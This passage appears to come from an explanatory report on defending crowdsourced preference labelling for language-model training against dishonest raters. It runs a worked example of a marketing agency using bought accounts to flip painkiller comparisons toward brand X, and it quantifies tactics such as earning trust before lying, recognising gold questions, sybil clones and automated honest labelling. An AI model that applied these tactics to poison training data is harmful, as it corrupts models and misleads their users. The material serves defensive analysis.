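D's accuracy is zero on the items where D lies, but D's vote still gets the log-odds weight of a rater who is 95% accurate. That weight is enough to overturn a 3–2 split among honest raters who are 80% accurate. If five such raters also label those items, D raises the error rate on them from 6% to 26%.

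If all votes counted equally, D could only force a tie in those splits, so the accurate estimate has made the attack more effective.

All of these methods have this problem because they estimate one accuracy, or one table of error rates, for each rater. Better data or a tighter bound would make the company's estimate of 0.95 more precise but would not protect the 5%.

### Excluding correlated raters

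Kleindessner and Awasthi also suggest a vote that uses the covariances. It gives log-odds weights to raters who seem to follow the one-coin model and no weight to the rest. This vote can stop a bloc whose members lie on the same items.

The table shows two attackers who lie on the same share of items and otherwise answer like honest raters with an accuracy of 0.8. The middle column gives the agreement rate expected from their true accuracies if they had no covariance.

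| Share of items they lie on | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.1% | 68.3% | 1.3 points |
| 5% | 63.5% | 69.6% | 6.1 points |
| 10% | 59.7% | 71.2% | 11.5 points |

If two raters share 1,000 items, chance typically moves their agreement rate by 1.5 points, so the method should detect a pair that lies on 10% of the items but would usually miss one that lies on 1%. With 200 shared items, chance moves the rate by 3.3 points, so even the 5% attack could go undetected.

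Exclusion doesn't work against an attacker without accomplices. Honest one-coin raters are equally likely to err on every item, so their errors don't depend on which items D lies about. D's covariance with each of them is therefore zero, and D isn't excluded by the vote. Kleindessner and Awasthi note that their theorem still holds if they replace the one-coin model with only two requirements, zero covariance and an error rate below one half. D meets both, so D qualifies as a good rater under the theorem.

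A bloc can hide in the same way by dividing its targets among its members. Each item then gets only one false label, but one is enough where the honest raters split 3–2. In the company's job, random assignment similarly spreads out the agency's accounts, so two of them rarely label the same painkiller comparison.

### Honest raters who struggle on the same items

The guarantee also depends on honest raters having no covariance, but hard items create it. Suppose honest raters err on 10% of the easier four fifths of items and 50% of the hard fifth. Their overall accuracy is 0.82, so they would agree on 70.5% of items if their errors were independent, but they agree on 75.6%. This excess of 5.1 points is almost as large as the excess for two attackers who lie together on 5% of items.

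If all honest raters find the same items hard, the company won't have the $n/2+2$ uncorrelated raters that the guarantee requires. The estimates also become biased:

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimate from three raters who share the hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Errs mostly on hard items, like the others | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Errs equally often on every item | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The method overrates raters who share the common difficulty and underrates an equally accurate rater who doesn't. A vote that excludes correlated raters could remove many honest people. It would keep someone who answered at random, because random answers don't covary with anything, but would give that person a weight close to zero.

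Attackers can also answer wrongly only on the more difficult items that they are skilled enough to solve. Kurve and colleagues call these adversaries "crafty". Honest raters also make most of their mistakes on difficult items, so a positive covariance with other raters doesn't distinguish crafty adversaries from honest people who found those items hard.

Before relying on any of these methods, the company can run the earlier test for excess agreement on its established raters, using items with trusted labels. If most pairs agree several points more than predicted, the guarantee doesn't apply. Estimating accuracy separately for easy and hard items would remove some of the covariance but leave fewer shared items for each estimate.

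## Using trusted labels when honest raters may be few

The methods in the previous section work only if more than half of the raters are honest. A company that recruits on a platform where people trade false accounts can't be sure of that, so it needs some labels from people it trusts, such as its own staff.

Suppose only 50 of the 250 accounts are honest. Steinhardt and colleagues observe that dishonest raters can then imitate the honest ones perfectly, except that they shuffle which item gets which rating. The other 200 accounts could form four groups of 50, each with its own false set of answers. The labels would then fit five sets of answers equally well, and even a perfect analysis of them could only list all five.

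Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call a problem list-decodable if an algorithm can produce a short list of answers that includes one close to the truth. In their semi-verified model, the company also has a small amount of trusted data, which it can use to choose from the list. The amount it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In the example, each false version is right on about half of the items, so a trusted label on a random item has about a 50% chance of ruling that version out. If the honest group's consensus is always right, seven trusted labels would have about a 97% chance of ruling out all four false versions.

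Trusted labels can help choose an answer from the list, but they can't improve the answers on it. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier methods produced lists of low accuracy, so the chosen answers were inaccurate too. A few random labels are also likely to miss false answers on only a few items. If one group lies only on the 100 painkiller comparisons, seven random labels have a 93% chance of missing them all.

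### Selecting the best items

Steinhardt and colleagues consider a requester who wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the best 1,000 of 10,000 model answers. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1. A fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable: they err independently and roughly agree with the requester about which items are better, though they may be harsher or more lenient. The other raters can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how reliable raters behave.

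Write $n$ for the number of raters, $m$ for the number of items and $\beta$ for the share of items to select. The aim is to select $\beta m$ items whose average quality is at most $\varepsilon$ below that of the best $\beta m$. The method has five steps:

1. Each rater rates about $k$ items, which the requester assigns at random.
2. After the raters have finished, the requester rates about $k_0$ random items.
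3. For every rater, the algorithm estimates which $\beta m$ items that rater would put at the top, including items the rater never saw.
4. It compares these lists with the requester's ratings and keeps the $\alpha n$ lists that match best.
5. It averages the lists it has kept and draws a single set of items from the average. If the set scores much worse than the average on a second sample of the requester's ratings, it draws again.

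The third step is the hardest, because two raters in a large job almost never rate the same item. The algorithm fills the gaps by limiting how many patterns the lists can follow. Reliable raters have nearly the same list, so one pattern covers them. The limit must allow about $1/\alpha$ patterns, since liars could form that many groups as large as the honest one.

Every list must also contain the same number of items. Otherwise, when good items are rare, a spammer who gives top marks to half the items at random would have more influence than an honest rater who praises one in ten.

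The requester rates items only after everyone else has finished, so liars can't know in advance which items to rate truthfully. The fourth step may keep some of the liars' lists, but only those that do well on a random sample of items. A list that is good except for a few chosen items can still pass.

### How the work grows

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the method succeeds with high probability if

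$$k\gtrsim\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}\cdot\frac{m}{n},\qquad k_0\gtrsim\frac{\ln\big(1/(\alpha\beta\varepsilon)\big)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that the formulas omit constants, so they show how the work grows but not how many ratings a job needs. The table sets $\beta=0.1$ and gives the work relative to the first row.

| Reliable raters, $\alpha$ | Permitted loss, $\varepsilon$ | Ratings by each rater | Ratings by the requester |
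|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 0.05 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 128 | 5.0 |

Halving the share of reliable raters has little effect on how many items the requester must rate, but it multiplies the number each rater must rate by eight. Neither number grows with the size of the job if raters and items increase together, so a requester with a million items and a million raters would have to rate no more items than one with 10,000 of each.

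The number of ratings needed from the requester is close to the minimum for any method, but the number needed from each rater is probably far higher than necessary. If the missing constant were 1, each rater in the first row would have to give about 1.6 million ratings, even with as many raters as items. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that a different formula might hold, which would give about 900 instead, again ignoring constants, but they haven't proved it.

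The guarantee also gets weaker if reliable raters are only slightly better than chance. For raters whose average ratings match the requester's, the loss is provably at most $2\varepsilon$. If items are either good or bad and reliable raters are right 60% of the time, the limit rises to $6\varepsilon$. Restoring the $2\varepsilon$ limit would take $3^4=81$ times as many ratings from each rater.

A targeted attack can succeed even when the permitted loss is small. When the company selects 1,000 answers with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guarantee allows 100 worthless answers to replace 100 excellent ones, so the marketing agency could get 100 answers about its painkiller selected. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would lower that number to 10, but each rater would have to do 10,000 times as much work.

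### Very small honest minorities

With enough raters, honest people can be a much smaller minority. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study raters who each label a random set of $r$ items. Honest raters err with probability $p$, and everyone else can lie in any way. A fixed number of trusted labels is enough to recover nearly all the true labels if

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

Suppose each rater labels two items and honest raters never err, so that $\alpha$ must exceed 1/4. Two items have four possible pairs of labels. Honest raters all give the true pair, so it makes up more than a quarter of the answers. The four pairs can't all exceed a quarter, so the company can rule out at least one. Repeating this for every pair of items leaves a small number of substantially different solutions, and the company uses the trusted labels to choose between them.

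If each rater labels ten items, the share of honest raters only has to exceed 1 in 1,024, or about 1 in 110 if honest raters err 20% of the time. At or below that share, liars can make every pattern of labels equally common, so the labels contain no information.

The method needs roughly $m^r$ raters to get enough answers on every set of items. For 10,000 items, that is around 100 million raters if each rates two items, and $10^{40}$ if each rates ten. The method can also leave a few items wrong. After the eliminations, any one item might still be an exception to the general pattern, and the company could find that exception only by checking a large share of the items.

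Meister and Valiant also suggest using the method to learn what one group wants, such as students in a large customer survey. A company would ask a few students to rate some products, then use their answers to find the pattern of student preferences in the survey. So in preference labelling, whoever chooses the trusted raters also chooses whose preferences count.

### Asking for a trusted label only when raters disagree

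The methods above use trusted labels on random items. Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, request one only when the raters don't agree strongly enough. Suppose 20% of raters are honest and never err. The other raters can then give a wrong label at most 80% of the votes, so a label with more than 80% must be right. Their algorithm requires 95% to allow for chance. If no label for an item reaches 95%, the algorithm requests a trusted label and removes every rater who got the item wrong.

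This would work well against the marketing agency if honest raters agreed about painkillers. Whenever the agency's accounts lied, honest votes would keep the majority below the cut-off, and the trusted label would show that the accounts had lied. Zeng and Shen's bound on how many raters each check removes implies that 29 trusted labels would be enough to raise the honest share from 20% to 70%. After that, the method would accept ordinary majority votes.

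But honest raters must have an error probability below $\alpha/16$ on every item, which is 1.25% in this example. People comparing model answers disagree much more often than that, so the method would keep needing trusted labels and removing honest people who held the less common view. For 10,000 items and 95% confidence, the formula also requires about 240 raters per item, nearly the company's whole pool. Zeng and Shen need fewer labels in total because they train a classifier, which requires labels for only a sample of items.

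### How many gold questions a test needs

Gold questions are the most common form of quality control in paid crowdsourcing, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020). The platform Figure Eight started raters with a quiz of ten gold questions by default and required 70% accuracy. The table shows how often raters would pass that quiz and two longer ones if each question had two possible answers.

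| Gold questions | Right answers to pass | Accuracy 0.9 | Accuracy 0.7 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 98.7% | 65% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 95.7% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 41 | 34 | 95.2% | 4.6% | Under 0.01% |

Ten questions exclude most people who guess but let through two thirds of those with an accuracy of 0.7. To classify raters with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.9 correctly at least 95% of the time, the company needs 41 questions, which would be about a fifth of the 200 labels each rater gives.

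No practical number of gold questions would expose a targeted attacker. In an earlier example, an account that lied on two of 200 items had an accuracy of 0.891, compared with 0.9 for an honest rater. Telling those two apart with the same confidence would take about 12,500 gold questions per account.

Raters may also adjust their effort to the test. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyse a rater who gets a bonus for passing and finds careful work tiring. As the test becomes longer and more precise, this rater can work just hard enough to stay above the pass mark, so the result stays uncertain for longer than an ordinary statistical calculation suggests. By their formula, going from 25 to 100 gold questions reduces the variance of the result by a factor of about 2.4, whereas it would fall exponentially if the rater's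 effort were fixed. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions.

### Why gold questions are usually easy

A gold question needs an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. If thoughtful people split evenly on a comparison, a rater's answer doesn't show whether they thought about it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that raters may legitimately prefer different answers in preference data, so gold questions are hard to find there.

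Liu and colleagues solve this by choosing the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. Experts can then remove unsuitable ones. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choices matched the human labels for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons on which it was most confident. They also tried these comparisons as gold questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. For comparison, they used gold questions that told raters which option to select. Raters who got every gold question right did better on the rest of the job than raters who missed one, and this gap was larger for the questions chosen by the reward model.

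That is good evidence that realistic gold questions can find careless raters. But these questions were chosen to exclude contested items, so a weight based on them has the same weakness as one that pools accuracy over easy items.

The reward model can also pass on the effects of an earlier attack. If false labels taught it to confidently prefer brand X, it might propose painkiller comparisons as gold questions with brand X as the right answer. Honest raters would then fail those questions. The experts who check the questions therefore need to judge each comparison before they see the model's choice.

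### When raters recognise gold questions

Gold questions cost money to write, so companies usually show the same small set to many raters. Checco and colleagues studied how raters could recognise the gold questions by sharing which questions they had seen. In their model of a job with 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold ones, the chance of recognising a gold question exceeded 99.9% after 50 cooperating raters had taken part.

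They then simulated the attack on records from two real jobs in which people classified sentences from political texts. The first had 336 raters and 2,700 questions, and the second had 230 raters and 13,371 questions. The simulation assumed that every rater cooperated and spent time only on questions that were probably gold. The raters' average accuracy stayed above the 70% cut-off throughout. On the first job, raters could finish in a fifth of the original time when there were few gold questions or few labels per item. On the second, they saved about half the time and lost 4% in accuracy.

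If raters guessed on ordinary questions and answered carefully only when they recognised a gold question, the labels on ordinary questions would be worthless. Weighting raters by their accuracy on gold questions would make this worse, because an account that got 95% of them right would have a log-odds weight of 2.94, the same as an honest rater who is 95% accurate.

A second experiment suggests that many people would behave better than the simulation assumes. Checco and colleagues asked 244 people to decide whether customer reviews mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group saw no hints, another saw every gold question marked, and a third saw marks that were often missing or uncertain. With perfect marks, people spent more time on gold questions but didn't neglect the others, and average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Unreliable marks made no measurable difference. But the participants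 knew that the requester had supplied the marks, and people who obtained the same information in secret might feel freer to neglect the other questions.

### Hiding gold questions from a bloc

Checco and colleagues estimate that if only 10% of raters cooperate, they save almost no time. The agency holds 10% of the accounts, but a small bloc can learn more when each rater answers many gold questions. Suppose the company has 100 gold questions and shows 41 to each of its 250 raters. The agency's 25 accounts would together see each gold question about ten times, and the average ordinary comparison less than once. An attacker with many accounts can also continue after losing a few while learning the gold set, so the cost of new accounts affects this defence too.

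Some countermeasures do little. Checco and colleagues found no statistically significant difference when they always showed the gold question that raters had seen least. Collecting more labels on ordinary questions helped only slightly. Flagging raters who answer ordinary questions too quickly risks punishing honest raters who are fast, and cheats can avoid being flagged by working on several tasks at once.

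More gold questions help, but Checco and colleagues estimate that increasing them from 4.4% to 12.4% of the questions would add 54% to the cost of their first job. Generating new gold questions automatically would work better if they looked different enough from one another, but this takes careful design for every job. Keeping the same raters for longer also helps, because fewer people then take the opening quiz and the company reveals fewer gold questions.

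To hide its gold questions completely by this measure, the company would have to send each one to only five raters, like any other comparison. It would then need $250\times41/5=2{,}050$ gold questions instead of 100.

### Checking labels afterwards

The company can keep raters from recognizing gold questions by having experts label a random sample of comparisons that raters have already finished, as the requester does in Steinhardt and colleagues' work. Five raters answer each comparison, so 2,050 audits would give each rater an average of 41 scored answers. The experts do as much work as they would for the hidden gold questions, and the company doesn't have to pay raters for 10,250 extra answers. But the scores arrive too late to keep a careless person out of the job, and a random sample includes comparisons on which experts disagree.

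Audits can also check the consensus labels directly. Suppose an attacker has altered 50 of the 10,000 labels. If the company audits $a$ labels at random, the chance of missing all 50 is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{49}\left(1-\frac{a}{10{,}000-i}\right).$$

This falls below 5% at $a=581$. The company needs far fewer audits if it knows where to look.

| Where the company looks | Comparisons | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one of the 50 |
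|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | 10,000 | 581 |
| Comparisons with a 3–2 split | 2,560 | 148 |
| Painkiller comparisons | 100 | 5 |

The second row uses the number of 3–2 splits expected if honest raters have an accuracy of 0.8, and assumes that all the altered labels are among those splits. But an attacker with enough accounts on an item could turn a close vote into a clear one and escape an audit of contested items. The company should therefore also check some comparisons on which raters agreed.

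An altered label found in an audit looks like an honest mistake. If five raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is wrong on about 6% of comparisons, so an audit of 581 labels would find about 34 honest mistakes and three altered labels. Auditing 20 of the painkiller comparisons would be more informative. If the agency had altered half of the painkiller labels, about ten of the 20 would be wrong, compared with about one otherwise, and nearly all the errors would favour brand X.

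A pharmacist can judge which answer about a painkiller is accurate, but on matters of taste the auditors need to represent the people whose preferences the company wants to measure.

Smaller attacks take many more audits to find. If the agency altered only five labels, the company would need to audit about 4,500 random labels from the batch, or 45 of the 100 painkiller comparisons, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. It would be simpler to have experts label all 100 comparisons and use their answers instead of the consensus. This would also remove the agency's influence over those labels.

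## Limiting fake accounts and weight that builds over time

Experts can label 100 painkiller comparisons, but not everything an attacker might want to change. For the rest of the batch, the company has to limit how much influence one party can gain by opening more accounts or by building up a good record over many batches.

### Why splitting pays

Log-odds weights add up across accounts. An account with an estimated accuracy of 0.95 has a weight of 2.94, so ten clones with the same record (a sybil attack) have a total weight of 29.4, as if they were ten independent raters. Giving every account an equal vote rewards one person for running many accounts just as much. Capping each account's weight doesn't help either, since ten accounts capped at 2 still have a total weight of 20.

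One person can multiply their total weight by ten, without doing more work, by spreading 200 labels over ten cloned accounts. This works because estimated accuracy is a proportion, so an account with 19 right answers out of 20 earns the same weight as one with 190 out of 200.

The company can make short records count for less by adding ten imaginary right answers and ten imaginary wrong ones to every record. The single account then has a weight of $\ln(200/20)=2.30$, and each short record has a weight of $\ln(29/11)=0.97$. But ten short records still total 9.7, more than four times the single account's weight. Adding more imaginary answers shrinks the short records' advantage without removing it, because a record's weight always grows more slowly than its length.

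### From a share of accounts to a price

Many of the guarantees described earlier hold if at most a share $f$ of the accounts are corrupt. If the pool has $h$ honest accounts, an attacker breaks that condition by adding more than

$$\frac{f\,h}{1-f}$$

accounts. With 250 honest accounts, that takes 28 accounts for a limit of 10%, 84 for 25% and 251 for one half. If accounts are free, none of these numbers protects the company. The guarantee is only as good as the price of an account.

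AlgorithmWatch's reporters tried to buy an account priced at $150. At that price, 84 accounts would cost $12,600 and 251 would cost $37,650, but these estimates are rough because they rest on one failed purchase.

An attacker also has to do the labelling that earns the weight. The attack pays if

$$k\,\big[a+m(e-s)\big] < vF,$$

where $k$ is the number of accounts, $a$ is the price of each and $m$ is the number of labels each one gives. A label costs the attacker $e$ to produce, and the platform pays $s$ for it. On the right, $F$ is the number of consensus labels that flip and $v$ is what each flip is worth to the attacker.

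Suppose the marketing agency buys some of the 250 places in the pool. Its accounts are right 95% of the time in the first two batches, carry that rating into the third, and lie on every painkiller comparison they get there. The platform assigns items at random, honest raters are right 80% of the time, and brand X is the wrong answer in all 100 painkiller comparisons. Each label costs the agency 10 cents more than the platform pays. If all votes count equally, the accounts don't need a record of accuracy, so they join only for the third batch.

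| Agency's accounts | Flips, log-odds weights | Cost per flip | Flips, equal votes | Cost per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | $210 | 8 | $530 |
| 50 | 47 | $230 | 19 | $440 |
| 75 | 64 | $250 | 33 | $390 |

With 25 accounts, the reliability weights cut the agency's cost per flip by more than half.

The labelling might make a profit. If the agency had a sufficiently accurate chatbot do the honest work for 5 cents a label, and the platform paid 30 cents, each account would earn $150 over 600 labels and cover its own cost. Requiring a longer record would then make the attack cheaper. The agency can also reuse accounts that escape detection to attack other jobs, which spreads their cost over more flips.

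### Checking who is behind an account

The company can make fake accounts harder to get by checking identities, but *DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues) finds problems with all the usual checks. Asking for a passport or credit card raises privacy concerns and scares users away. Text-message verification works badly against someone with cheap phone accounts. Attackers can copy CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy only for humans) onto their own websites, where visitors solve them. A platform that pays its workers can ask for more identification than a public website can, because it has to know whom to pay. But verified accounts are bought and sold, so the person who passed the check may not be the one who does the labelling.

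In *AVeCQ* (Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2023), a registration authority checks each rater's identity and issues a certificate. Raters then work anonymously, using cryptographic proofs to show that their quality score is above the requester's minimum without revealing the score.

Anonymity would normally let a rater whose score has dropped go back to an older, better one. AVeCQ prevents this by adding every updated score to a shared record and having raters prove that their current score is in it. Someone who reuses an old score uses the same entry twice, which is easy to detect and breaks their anonymity. Raters therefore can't get rid of a bad score, as long as the authority never certifies the same person twice. The cryptography can't detect whether a certified person has rented their account to someone else.

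Once the company knows which accounts belong to one person, it can cap their combined weight. A joint cap of 2 reduces the combined weight of ten accounts from 29.4 to 2. An agency that rents accounts from 25 real people would still get a separate cap for each person.

Some systems instead require computing time for each account. Under earlier methods, honest users had to use computing time in proportion to the attacker's. *Peace Through Superior Puzzling* presents a method in which the total computing time used by honest users grows in proportion to $\sqrt{TJ}+J$, where $T$ is the rate at which the attacker uses computing time and $J$ is the rate at which honest users join. If $T$ is 10,000 and $J$ is 100, the formula gives 1,100, ignoring constants. This is useful where accounts are otherwise free, but a little computing time adds almost nothing to a price of $150.

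### Starting weights and abandoned accounts

An attacker can also abandon an account with a damaged record and open a new one. If new accounts start with an average rater's weight, an attacker gains by replacing any account that falls below average, as long as the extra weight is worth more than the price of a new account. Yu and colleagues point out that any positive starting trust lets an attacker with an endless supply of new accounts do unlimited damage over time.

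They also reject trial periods. If an account has to vote correctly on ten items before its votes count, an attacker can vote correctly on ten and then cheat. The system ignores those ten correct votes, so nobody benefits from them. A labelling company can do slightly better by waiting until the end of the batch, then counting the trial labels of accounts that turned out to be accurate.

Starting new raters at zero weight is safer, but it wastes the work of the honest ones. If a fifth of the company's raters are new in each batch and their labels get no weight, the company pays for 10,000 labels per batch that it doesn't use.

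Attackers who lie only about chosen targets rarely need to abandon an account, because a few lies barely lower its weight. Giving new accounts a low starting weight matters mainly after a ban, when the attacker has to buy another account and build up its weight again.

### Random assignment and grouping

An attacker who can choose items needs three accounts to outvote the honest raters on a comparison with five labels. If the platform assigns items at random, the attacker needs about 150 of the 250 accounts to hold three of the five places on average. Random assignment makes the attack harder by much more than most identity checks do, and it doesn't require honest raters to submit documents.

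Another option is to count accounts as one rater if they share payment details or agree with each other unusually often, though this carries the risk of false alarms described earlier.

On social networks, defenders also look at who is friends with whom, since fake accounts tend to have few links to real users. Yu and colleagues explain that, at best, this limits the number of fake accounts to roughly the number of friendships between honest users and accounts the attacker controls. That may still be too many, because on many sites no more than 1% of honest users vote on any one item. If every user has ten friends, an attacker who takes over 0.1% of honest accounts gains enough links to support fake accounts equal to 1% of all users. Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu, in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, add that the usual methods assume links to honest users are hard to get, and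 that these methods miss a simple type of attack already seen online.

| Defence | What it assumes | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The person who registers also does the labelling | Buy or rent verified accounts |
| Certified registration | The authority never certifies one person twice | Recruit people who have their own certificates |
| Zero starting weight | Earning weight costs more than the platform pays for the work | Automate the honest labelling |
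| Cap per person | The company knows which accounts share an owner | Spread the accounts over real people |
| Random assignment | Raters can't choose, skip or swap items | Add accounts until enough of them meet the targets |
| Grouping | One party's accounts behave alike or share details | Coordinate only on the target items |

### A rater who is accurate until it matters

The company may also update weights after each round, as it learns which labels were right. In a multiplicative-weights scheme, every rater starts with a weight of 1, and each mistake multiplies that rater's weight by a fixed factor, here 0.8.

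Suppose five honest raters each make a mistake in exactly one round out of five. An attacker makes no mistakes for 500 rounds, so its weight stays at 1 while each honest rater's falls to $0.8^{100}$. The attacker then lies in every round. Even if all five honest raters are right from then on, lie number $L$ succeeds as long as

$$0.8^{\,L-1} > 5\times 0.8^{100},$$

which is true up to $L=93$.

| Accurate rounds before the first lie | Successful lies in a row, one account | Ten identical accounts |
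|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 14 |
| 100 | 13 | 24 |
| 500 | 93 | 104 |

This attacker gains more by waiting than by adding accounts. Ten accounts add only 11 successful lies, however long the record, because each lie reduces the weight of all ten by a fifth.

Theorems about such schemes usually limit *regret*, which is the consensus's total error minus that of the best single rater in hindsight. Regret is low if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In the 500-round example, each honest rater makes 100 mistakes and the attacker makes 93. The consensus makes the same 93 mistakes, plus perhaps one in the early rounds. The attacker is therefore the best rater in hindsight, and regret is close to zero even though the attacker won every round it wanted. Low regret limits total error over all rounds, but an attacker can still choose the rounds in which the errors occur.

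If the company counted only the last 50 rounds, the attacker could tell at most two or three successful lies in a row. Honest raters' weights would also be less precise, because the company would be judging them on much less evidence.

All of this assumes the company learns the right answer after each round. If it scores raters against its own consensus instead, successful lies count as correct, so the attacker can keep lying indefinitely.

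The company can test a scheme that carries weights forward by replaying old batches in order, with some real accounts altered to simulate attackers. These accounts keep their real labels in the early batches and give false labels to the target items in the last one. Repeating the test with one, two and five honest batches shows how much influence an attacker can build up.

### Strategic raters and changing weights

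Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply a similar scheme to preference labels. Each rater reports a probability that the first of two answers is better, and the system trains the language model on the weighted average of these reports. Customers' experience later shows which answer was actually preferred. If $\hat P_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s report on comparison $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 when the first answer was preferred and 0 otherwise, the weight after a round of $m$ comparisons is

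$$w_i^{\text{new}}=w_i\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j}(\hat P_{ij}-y_j)^2\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ controls how quickly weights change.

Raters might exaggerate to pull the average towards their own view. Hao and Duan prove that exaggerating under this rule lowers the weight a rater can expect to have over time. For example, someone who believes there is a 70% chance that the first answer is better expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1. Hao and Duan also prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$. If the system takes a plain average or a median of the reports, regret can grow in proportion to $T$.

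The result doesn't cover collusion or multiple accounts. Its definition of truthfulness compares one rater's honest reports with the same rater's false ones, holding everyone else's reports fixed. The result also assumes that raters want as much total weight as possible. The marketing agency wants weight only to make its false answers count for more, and it loses little weight when it gives them. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ at about 0.12. An account that confidently gives the wrong answer on one of a round's 50 comparisons then loses only about 0.24% of its weight.

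This model has a fixed set of raters, so it doesn't cover what happens when new accounts join. Weights start at 1 and can only fall. If a platform also started new accounts at 1, each would outweigh almost every established rater, and attackers would gain by replacing their accounts as often as they could.

Hao and Duan's simulations used randomly generated preferences and right answers. They show that the weights favour accurate raters when the assumptions hold, but they don't show how real people would respond to the rule.

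### The influence limiter

Regret combines the error from trusting bad information with the error from ignoring good information. Resnick and Sami put a limit on the first kind and accept some of the second. Their influence limiter, mentioned earlier as a kind of cap, gives every rater a budget that starts at $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of fake accounts the system has to withstand and $c$ is the total damage it will tolerate. Each rating goes through three steps:

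1. The system works out how far the rating would move its prediction for the item.
2. It moves the prediction only so far that, if the rating turns out to be wrong, the added error can't exceed the rater's budget.
3. When the right answer is known, it adds any reduction in error to the rater's budget, or subtracts any increase.

Because a budget can't fall below zero, a rater's harmful ratings can't outweigh their helpful ones by more than $c/n$. Together, $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ in net damage, whatever share of the raters they make up.

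For example, suppose the measure is squared error and a rating would move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. If the rating is wrong, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.81, so the rater needs a budget of 0.56 for the full move. With $c=0.25$ and $n=25$, a new rater has a budget of 0.01 and can move the prediction only to about 0.51. If the rating is right, the budget nearly doubles. After seven correct ratings like this, the rater has full influence.

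If the system had to withstand 2,500 fake accounts instead of 25, the starting budget would be 0.0001 and full influence would take 14 correct ratings. A hundredfold increase in fake accounts therefore means each honest rater makes only seven more ratings at reduced influence. In general, the information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of $n/c$.

Resnick and Sami prove that no equally robust method can avoid a loss of this order. Until a rater has given enough ratings, the system can't distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser, so it has to restrict both. To withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, a system would have to ignore honest raters completely. So even with the limiter, the company needs a way to make accounts hard to create in large numbers.

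Clones gain little budget, because repeating an opinion barely changes the prediction, but an attacker can still build up a budget with accurate labels and then use it to distort the predictions it targets. Moving the predicted probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1 adds 0.80 to the squared error, so doing this on 100 painkiller comparisons takes a budget of 80. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.24 to the budget. Once the agency's 25 accounts had full influence, they could build up the 80 with about 333 such moves, or about 13 each. They would need more in practice, because many of their labels would arrive after other raters had already settled the prediction.

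The limiter also measures damage only at the moment of the rating. If a false rating causes errors on later items, that harm doesn't count against the rater's budget.

### Trust only for useful votes

DSybil, a defence by Yu and colleagues, recommends items such as news stories to one user, who reports whether each recommended item was good. Every account starts with zero trust. If the accounts that voted for an item have enough combined trust, DSybil recommends that item. Otherwise it picks an item at random.

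Accounts gain trust only when a randomly picked item turns out to be good. Those that voted for it with no trust first share a small starting amount, and then the trust of everyone who voted for it doubles. If a recommended item is bad, everyone who voted for it loses half their trust. Voting for a good item that already has enough trusted support earns nothing, so attackers can't build trust by agreeing with popular choices. However, attackers can sometimes stop honest voters from earning trust by supporting good items themselves.

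The expected number of bad recommendations is at most

$$\frac{1+2p}{p f}\;D\,\big\lceil\log_2 4(W+M)\big\rceil,$$

where $p$ is the share of items that are good, and $W$ and $M$ are the largest numbers of honest and fake accounts that vote on any one item. $D$ is the smallest number of like-minded honest users whose votes together cover a share $f$ of the good items. With $p=f=0.5$, $D=5$ and $W=1{,}000$, the limit is 520 bad recommendations if $M$ is 1,000 and 1,440 if $M$ is ten billion. On a year of data from Digg, Yu and colleagues found that about 12% of recommendations would be bad with ten billion fake voters per item, or 4% if the user had already used DSybil for a month when the attack began.

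DSybil has an easier job, which explains why these results seem to contradict Resnick and Sami's. It can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time only if the number voting on any one item is limited. It also needs to find just one good item in each round, while the labelling company needs the right answer on every comparison, including the ones that attackers care about most.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later method that limits the damage from each malicious user while protecting several groups with incompatible tastes at once. This would suit preference labels, but the method is for users who repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another, and raters who label comparisons separately make no such decisions.

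### Community Notes

X's Community Notes uses many of these ideas on a large public platform. Contributors rate each note, which adds context to a misleading post, as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the scoring system, which models contributor $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

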